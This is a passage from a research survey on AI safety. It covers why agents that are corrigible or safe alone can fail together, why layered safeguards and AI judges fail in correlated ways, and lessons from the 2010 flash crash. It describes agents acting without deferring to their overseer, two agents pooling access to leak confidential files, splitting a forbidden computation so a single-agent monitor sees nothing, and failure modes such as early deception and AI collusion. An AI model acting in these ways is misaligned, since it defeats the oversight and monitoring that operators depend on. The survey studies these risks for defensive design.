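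The published version of the paper replaces this game with one whose only pure equilibrium is the bad one. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm and answer to the same manager. If both campaigns run, they share a fixed budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Both σ and β equal 1.

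With the other agent off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it prefers to wait. But if the second agent launches its campaign, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting, because the manager might then run only the campaign it considers bad. Likewise, if the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. So both launch without asking.

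Both agents would receive the same true profit, so they are not rivals. They fail to wait because they disagree about the campaigns and because the manager sometimes makes mistakes. If the manager always chose the most profitable option available, waiting would never be worse than launching. The example also puts both agents very close to the threshold of 0.5. By the paper's formula, launching together would no longer be an equilibrium if each agent expected its own campaign to earn less than 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount.

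### When corrigibility carries over

Individual corrigibility always carries over to the group if the value of both agents acting is exactly the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the agents hold about those values, and the argument extends to any number of agents. Whether the second agent acts, waits or switches off, its choice adds equally to the expected value of each of the first agent's three options, so the first agent's ranking of them doesn't change. A sum of individual rewards also let the designer of a robot fleet plan for each robot separately.

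In other cases, the result depends on what an agent's action adds once the other has acted. If u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two actions alone and f(u₁, u₂) is their value together, the first agent's contribution is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the first agent still prefers to wait if and only if its beliefs about z meet the single-agent condition. Suppose the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. With σ and β equal to 1, an agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 would wait if the other were off. If the other acts, the agent's expected contribution is 0.55, which is above the threshold, so it acts too.

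Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a slight departure from it breaks the general guarantee. Many groups could still be corrigible. With the same bonus of 0.15, an agent whose expected value is between −0.5 and 0.35 would still wait when the other acts, which is 85% of the range in which it would wait on its own. A small departure from additivity therefore matters mainly for agents that were already close to the threshold.

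The model also leaves out much of what real agents could do. Its agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs, which stay fixed. Communication could help agents agree to wait, but it could also let one agent mislead another.

### Harmless capabilities that combine

A group can also become unsafe because of what its members can do, regardless of their preferences. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models an AI system as a set of capabilities, with rules for which capabilities unlock others. A set is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability.

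Suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send emails outside but can't read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can if the first passes the files to the second. Spera's proof needs only this structure: two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and a rule that having both unlocks a forbidden capability f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but {u₁, u₂} is not.

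Spera acknowledges that this is "not a new mathematical observation" and that security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. Spera's contribution is applying the idea to AI agents and working out when the problem arises. If every rule requires only one capability, two agents together can unlock only what one or the other could already unlock alone, so safety carries over. The problem can arise only when some rule requires several capabilities at once.

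Such rules seem to be common. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for AI systems that use tools, Spera found that 42.6% included a step that required several capabilities together. This is evidence of how tools depend on one another, but it doesn't measure how often their combinations are dangerous.

The result also suggests checking the agents' combined capabilities. An analyst pools the capabilities of all the agents, applies every rule until nothing new appears, and looks for anything forbidden. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook. Spera also proposes listing the smallest unsafe combinations in advance, so that operators can quickly screen each new group. But the list can be very long. If a forbidden outcome has twenty prerequisites, and each can be supplied by either of two tools, the list would contain over a million combinations.

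The check will miss a dangerous combination that nobody has written into its rules. It can also raise false alarms about groups whose members can't share their capabilities.

### Agents that are safe until a message arrives

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that safety isn't compositional, using two agents, one of which sends the other a single message. The sender sends a fixed number i and does nothing else. The receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives its own fixed number j, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, since the sender never runs a program and the receiver never gets a message. The pair is unsafe exactly when i = j. Transition independence would exclude this case, because one agent's message couldn't change another's state.

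No list of approved agents can permit every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. A sender of 1 is safe with a receiver that responds to 2, and a sender of 2 is safe with a receiver that responds to 1. A list that permits both pairs must include all four agents, so it also permits the unsafe pair of a sender of 1 and a receiver that responds to 1. The list can exclude that pair only by rejecting an agent that would be safe with a different partner.

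Franco and Gershenson count an agent as safe alone if it is safe for every starting input when it receives no further messages. A stricter test would require the agent to avoid the dangerous program whatever messages it receives, and the receiver would fail it. If every agent in a group passes the stricter test, no agent in the group will ever run the dangerous program, so this property is compositional.

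Even if no agent runs a dangerous program, the agents might get the same result in pieces. One could run a harmless program and pass its output to another, which runs a second harmless program, so that together the two programs do what the dangerous one does. A monitor that watches only one agent would see nothing forbidden.

When memory and running time are limited, one can in principle decide whether a whole group is safe. But Franco and Gershenson construct groups in which each agent takes constant time to check, while checking the group is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially long.

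### Secure parts, insecure systems

Computer security researchers faced the same difficulty in the 1980s. Separate teams build the components of a large system, so it would help if proving each component secure also proved the whole system secure. McCullough (1987), in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, studied whether security survives when components are connected. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough showed that several standard definitions of security can fail for the connected system even when every component meets them. One was noninterference, which roughly requires that what secret users do has no effect on what public users see.

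*Formal approaches to information hiding* also describes a system that meets another of these definitions but still leaks. The definition requires that public users can't deduce what a secret user enters. In a simplified version of the example, a device picks a random bit x, shows it to the secret user, and takes a bit y from her. It then publishes 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. If she chooses y without looking at x, the published bit is random and reveals nothing about y. But if she looks first, she can make the device publish 0 by choosing y = x, or 1 by choosing y = 1 − x. The device works the same way in both cases. The leak is possible because its output can influence its next input.

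Feedback like this often determines whether security carries over. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference carries over when there is no feedback between components. They also gave a method of connecting components with feedback that preserves noninterference. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that several related properties survive when one system passes its output to the next, but only some of them are sure to survive when output also flows back.

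Security researchers could also choose a stricter property, such as restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990) described in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. A connected system has this property whenever all its components have it. But Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) objected that such properties may be stricter than each component's actual connections require. They proposed a version of noninterference that takes those connections into account, with conditions on what each component may rely on and what it must guarantee.

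These failures also occur in practice. Attackers have exploited interactions between components in web browsers, network protocols and system software, according to SoS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a page from a research network on the science of security.

### Proving each part safe under assumptions

Shi and colleagues used assume-guarantee reasoning, which is older than McCullough's results. Spera traces it to work by Jones in 1983. An analyst proves that each part meets a guarantee as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption, then checks that the other parts' guarantees satisfy that assumption.

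Franco and Gershenson's receiver would be guaranteed never to run the dangerous program as long as nobody sends it the number j. A sender that sends a different number can guarantee that condition, so the pair is safe. The proof correctly fails for a sender that sends j, because that pair is unsafe. The analyst still examines each agent separately, but also records what each needs from the other.

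The reasoning can become circular when each agent's guarantee relies on the other agent's behavior. Suppose each of two robots is guaranteed to stay out of a corridor if the other stays out. Both guarantees could be true even if both robots entered, because neither robot's condition would have been met. This circularity is not a problem if each robot is guaranteed to stay out at each step as long as the other stayed out at all earlier steps. Then, if both start outside, neither can be the first to enter.

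The two systems in the cyber crisis choose simultaneously, so they have no earlier step to rely on. Each will wait if it expects the other to wait, but this is true in the bad equilibrium as well as the good one, so the proof requires an unconditional premise. If A's designers could bind it to wait and B knew this, B's best choice would be to wait too.

McLean pointed out that a general composition principle by Abadi and Lamport, which allows for assumptions about the environment, does not directly apply to many confidentiality properties. The principle covers properties that can be checked on a single run of a system, such as whether a robot entered a corridor. Whether a secret has leaked also depends on what other runs were possible. For example, an observer who sees a 0 learns nothing about the secret if every possible secret could have produced that 0.

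### When the other agents are unknown or still learning

An analyst who knows nothing about the other agents must prove that each agent is safe whatever the others do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that this requirement can be too restrictive, using an example with the same structure as the corridor with room for only one robot. If each robot must be safe whatever the other does, neither can ever enter, even if the team would do best with the first robot inside. If the second robot is obliged always to wait, the first can enter.

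Adalat and colleagues use this idea for agents that learn together. A program checks each set of obligations, one per agent, against a model of the environment before the agents use it. It certifies the set only if the agents can meet all their obligations together and doing so keeps the group safe. The agents then learn which certified set earns the most reward. A shield removes any action that would break an agent's current obligation, so learning can't invalidate the proof. The individual shields of Melcer and colleagues also keep agents safe, but this method improves on them by searching for the safe arrangement that earns the most reward.

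The method requires control over every agent, a shared goal and a sufficiently accurate model of the environment. One company can't normally put a shield on another company's agent. It can either make no assumptions about that agent and give up every action that is safe only if the agent cooperates, or assume the agent will keep behaving as it has, in which case the guarantee holds only while that is true. Even if a learning agent is unlikely to break this assumption at any one step, the risk adds up over a long run.

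A monitor can at least detect some of these failures. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) introduces ContrAgent, a program that checks a language-model agent's use of tools against a contract and can block actions. The contract lists what the agent must do separately from what it may assume about its environment, so an operator can tell whether the agent broke its guarantee or an assumption failed. The paper describes its contracts as only "a first step toward the composition" of guarantees for several agents. If someone else's agent makes an assumption fail, the operator learns that the guarantee no longer applies but may be unable to restore it.

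## Do different AI models and layered safeguards fail together?

Different AI models often fail on the same inputs, and so do safeguards that work in similar ways. They fail together much more often than if their failures were independent, though less often than if their failures were perfectly correlated. Much of the overlap among models seems to come from inputs that are hard for all of them, and how much comes from shared flaws is still unclear. Either way, multiplying the separate failure rates will underestimate the chance that everything fails at once.

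### From one in ten billion to one in ten

Defence in depth means stacking several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this could help. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of harm. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one of the ten.

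Most real stacks probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Nuclear risk analysts handle partial correlation with a number called the beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes it as the probability that a failure has a common cause that takes out the other channels too. In the simplest version, an analyst splits each safeguard's failure probability Q into two parts. A common cause that disables every safeguard contributes βQ, and independent faults contribute (1 − β)Q. With n safeguards,

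P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^n

In the earlier example of a hundred systems, a tenth of their risk comes from a shared shock, so β = 0.1. The next table applies the formula to safeguards that each fail 10% of the time.

| Share of failures from a common cause (β) | Two safeguards all fail | Three all fail | Ten all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 10^-10 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1% |
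| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If each safeguard fails 10% of the time and 1% of those failures have a cause common to all the safeguards, ten safeguards fail together one time in a thousand, which is ten million times as often as independence predicts. If 10% of failures have a common cause, a third safeguard still helps a little, but no number of safeguards can bring the risk of them all failing together below 1%. To lower it further, the designer would have to reduce the common cause itself.

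β is hard to estimate because new AI safeguards have short track records and testing can't confirm very small joint failure rates. At a rate of 10^-10, a tester would need about ten billion trials to see one joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

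### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. Such a system can be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

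Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the task with one another. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

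Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Distance between the programmers didn't prevent common faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

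Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. Their programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is 180 degrees or zero. These programmers forgot the same one of these cases. The rest of their code differed, so the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times. But whenever it made the second program fail, it also made the first fail.

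The experiment covered one task and fairly short programs, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that it tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. They had concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it is useless.

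### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this could happen without any contact between programmers. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. This fraction measures how difficult x is. If a designer picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

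P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the squared mean failure rate, which is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative. It is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult.

Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each program fails independently on 10% of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each program then fails 1% of the time. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together 0.01% of the time. They actually fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), because both can fail only when the input is hard. The difference of 0.09 percentage points equals the variance in failure probability across inputs. With ten programs, the probability that all fail is 10^-11, a billion times the 10^-20 expected under independence.

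The programs in this example are conditionally independent, but hard inputs can make them fail together, just as bad food made both touring actors ill.

Voting can even raise the failure rate when some inputs are hard for most programs. Suppose 1.25% of inputs are so misleading that 80% of programs fail on them, and no program fails on anything else. A single program fails 1% of the time. A majority of three fails on 89.6% of the misleading inputs, or 1.12% of all inputs. Adding more programs moves the failure rate towards 1.25%, because the majority is usually wrong on the misleading inputs.

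Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the designer draws both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulty of an input for methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if each method tends to do well where the other does badly, so joint failures are rarer than independence predicts. For example, if methods A and B each fail on 1% of inputs, but the inputs that are hard for A are always easy for B, the two never fail together. The methods must have different weak points to produce this result, and keeping the teams apart isn't enough to ensure that.

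### Language models choose the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard hosted by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

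Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship.

Shared wrong answers weaken majority votes. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several options, but it can lose if they all go to the same one. The benchmark study *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered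 correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote provides no way to identify which one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond what two models' accuracy alone would produce. Their measure has the form

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed rate of agreement and c_exp is the rate expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The full version, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

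Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, meaning that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models were all available by early 2025, and if the trend has continued, newer models' mistakes overlap even more. Both studies of leaderboards used multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible wrong answers.

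### Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, with AI systems instead of students writing the programs. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. There were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

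Using different programming languages didn't prevent the overlap. The Python, Rust and Pascal programs each had 419 joint failures within their own language. Most of the faulty programs failed on two of the fifteen conditions in the specification, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a much smaller one would contain them.

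When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for one program would have been 173. The groups failed roughly 400 times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, which would have given an average of about 0.3 failures.

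Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded any solution that failed three basic tests. A majority vote among five of the remaining solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five solutions came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages, and changing the prompt made little difference.

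Failures on different inputs sometimes had the same cause. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in the grid were arranged.

Ron and colleagues recommend voting, while Nogueira and colleagues advise checking the best single model first. Their results are compatible, because voting can beat an average program and still lose to the best one. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97 in groups of three, while the better model in that pair scored 0.98 alone. A designer who doesn't know which model is best may still gain from a vote. None of the twelve models was among the largest of its time, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger models.

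### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Joint failures alone don't show that models share a flaw. Suppose two models answer a set of yes-or-no questions. Both always get the easy half right, but on the hard half each is right only 50% of the time, independently of the other. Each model is right on 75% of all the questions, so the chance agreement used to calculate κ is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. They actually agree on 75%, which gives a κ of 0.33. The excess agreement comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions.

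Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate the two explanations using past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, which estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, so difficulty could account for nearly all of the overlap between a typical pair.

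Ten models that answered 1,500 new questions still showed a small positive dependence after the adjustment (estimated at 0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093). The groups of models that tended to fail together hardly matched the companies that made them, so the number of vendors is a poor measure of how many independent opinions there are.

The near-zero median warrants caution because past results were complete enough to compare only 3,253 of 77,815 possible pairs of models. A median is also a poor guide to unusual pairs, such as the Google and Writer models. A more serious problem is that the adjustment estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same falsehood, they would all miss the questions about it, and the adjustment would treat those questions as hard. Zinner's result is therefore better evidence against strong links between typical pairs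 of models than against a flaw that nearly all models share.

Goel and colleagues also looked at difficulty. They found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why better models share more mistakes. That doesn't necessarily contradict Zinner, who asked how much overlap remains between models after accounting for difficulty, rather than why the overlap grows with accuracy.

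Joint failures are a problem for an operator who relies on several models, whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. In the example with 10% hard inputs, two programs failed together ten times as often as independence predicts, though they shared no flaw. If two models share a flaw, replacing one of them with a model that lacks it helps, but switching models does little for inputs that are hard for every available model. The operator could instead send such inputs to a person, train the models on them, or add a check that handles them easily. For example, running a program can reveal an error that every model misses when reading the code.

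Models can also fail together because they all receive the same bad input. In one of Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Zinner found in two comparisons that giving each model its own sources of information did less to separate the models' failures than switching to a different model service.

### Seven techniques and the conditions that could defeat them

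Researchers can't yet measure how often techniques for making advanced AI safe would fail together, because the most important failures would involve systems more capable than today's. Dung and Mai instead judged which of seven conditions, which they call failure modes, could cause each of seven techniques to fail.

The first failure mode is that developers may be unwilling to accept the expense or the loss of performance. The second is very high AI capability or a sudden jump in it. The third is early deception, in which a system learns to feign good behaviour before training has made it safe. The fourth is collusion between AI systems. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in other areas. The last two are hard evaluation, where judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, and poor generalisation,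 where good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | Basic idea | Failure modes, in Dung and Mai's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the outputs they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI does the rating, following written principles | All except cost |
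| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except early deception, with cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception and poor generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, with capability and collusion unclear |
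| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the results | Cost and poor generalisation |

The first three techniques require few extra resources and fit today's training methods, but they have almost the same failure modes, so a developer who combined them would still be exposed to most of the conditions that make each one fail. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, poor generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Poor generalisation is the most widely shared failure mode, affecting every technique except Scientist AI.

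The comparison gives no probabilities, so it can't show how strongly the failures are correlated. Suppose a shared failure mode has a 10% chance of occurring, and each of two techniques fails half the time when it occurs and never otherwise. Each technique then fails 5% of the time overall. Both fail together 2.5% of the time if their failures are independent once the shared failure mode has occurred, and 5% of the time if they always fail together. If there were no shared failure mode and the two techniques each failed 5% of the time independently, both would fail 0.25% of the time. Each technique's own failure rate is the same in all three cases, and the first two cases would look identical in the table.

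Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgements are inconsistent. They mark iterated amplification as free of early deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also mark high capability as unclear for Scientist AI in the table, but call it a failure mode in the text. Their ratings are useful as hypotheses about where to look for correlated failures. The comparison leaves out safeguards such as monitoring, which developers might add to any of these techniques.

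### AI models that check other AI models

When one AI model reviews another's work, both can fail together if the reviewer accepts the kind of mistake the other makes. Kim and colleagues tested this by having a model judge other models' answers against its own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

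Choosing a judge model from another company may not be enough to make its judgments independent. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to one AI system that writes software and another that checks it. To measure how correlated their failures are, a developer can divide the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else has planted. If it misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, so the writer's flaws get past the checker 1.5 times as often as they would if the failures were independent. A ratio below 1 would mean that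 the checker is better at finding this writer's flaws than planted ones. The ratio is specific to the pair, so a checker that works well with one writer may work badly with another.

### Rules and AI judges

Yang measured joint failures among five checks that screen an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked.

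The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If these misses were independent, the rules and the judge would both miss 1.4% of the actions, and they actually both missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. When one of these judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

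Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

Here P_joint is the rate at which all the checks miss together, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The formula gives about 1.3 layers for the two judges. When Yang counted passing an action to a human as a miss, every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules plus any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Adding a judge from another company helped little.

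These results fit Littlewood and Miller's theory, since a list of text patterns and a language model work in very different ways. They don't establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, because there were too few joint misses for Yang's statistical test for near-independence to be conclusive. Yang also couldn't determine how much of the overlap between judges came from difficulty. The estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which checks Yang used to measure difficulty and whether passing an action to a human counted as a miss.

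The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and added missing rules after seeing failures in another. On the third collection, which covered areas such as cloud services and databases, the rules missed 46 of the 87 actions they should have blocked. There were too few cases to show whether the rules' failures still overlapped less with the judges' failures than the judges' failures did with one another. Even if two checks fail independently, one with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other misses.

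Improving one check doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. Yang found that an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. All of these figures come from a fixed set of actions that nobody had adapted to get past the checks. An attacker would look for actions that every check misses, so the joint failure rate under attack could be much higher.

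## What do market crashes show about testing each trader alone?

A trading program can behave in a crash just as it did on quiet days, so even an accurate test of that program alone can fail to predict a crash. Each trader's sales change the prices and volumes that others respond to, and many traders own the same assets or follow similar rules. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about twenty minutes, although no news explained the fall.

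### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash of May 6, 2010. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) includes their staffs' joint findings, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

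At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold many contracts for long, so they soon began selling again, often to one another. According to the joint report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before trading paused, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other buyers were withdrawing, and by 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start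 of the day.

At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had dropped by nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a separate study that uses the full record of orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it was almost back to its earlier level.

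The fall spread to shares partly because some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold shares at the same time to profit from the price gap. Many shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

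### How selling could speed up selling

The selling rule created a feedback loop. The program's own sales counted towards trading volume, and so did every later resale of a contract. When volume rose in one minute, the program sold more contracts in the next.

A made-up example shows how much this depends on the other traders. Suppose unrelated trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in total, counting the original sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next minute it sells

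S′ = 0.09 × (10,000 + kS)

| Minute | Contracts sold if k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,710 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,439 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 3,095 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 3,686 | 8,959 |

The program follows the same rule in every column. With k = 5, sales level off at about 1,640 a minute, and with k = 10, at 9,000. When k exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, sales keep growing until the order is complete or trading stops.

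Faster selling pushes the price down if new buyers don't arrive at the same pace, and a falling price can scare off the remaining buyers. A rule that slowed selling as the price fell would have weakened this feedback loop.

The real program sold much faster than normal volumes would have allowed. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 and a half minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. The loop may not explain all of the difference, because trading was also heavy that day for other reasons.

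### Why a test on recorded prices would have missed it

Developers can test a trading rule by running it on recorded prices and volumes. On the records of 3–5 May, this program would have sold its contracts gradually over more than two hours, at the recorded prices. Its sales could not have raised the recorded volume, lowered the recorded prices or driven any buyer away. Such a test sets k to zero and so assumes the transition independence that let designers plan for each warehouse robot separately.

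When testing a trader alone, a developer could include an estimate of how far each sale moves the price, but an estimate based on ordinary days can be wrong for a much larger order. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the accounts that normally bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings. Together, these accounts never held more than a net 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, including the day of the crash. They could easily have absorbed a trial sale of 750 contracts, so a developer would have learned little from it about an order a hundred times as large.

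Kirilenko and colleagues also measured how the holdings of the 16 most active of these accounts, which they called high-frequency traders, changed from second to second as prices moved. The relationship while prices were crashing was not significantly different from the one on the previous three days. These firms never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on the day of the crash or before it. Someone who had studied one of them on 3–5 May could have predicted its behaviour on 6 May fairly well without predicting the crash.

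The slower intermediaries did change their trading pattern during the fall. A test on quiet days could therefore have been wrong about them as well, because it would not have included the conditions in which they traded differently.

Simulating traders together can reveal risks that replaying records can't. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up existing orders to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. That ratio describes the whole market, so testing a single trader can't measure it.

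### The dispute over the cause

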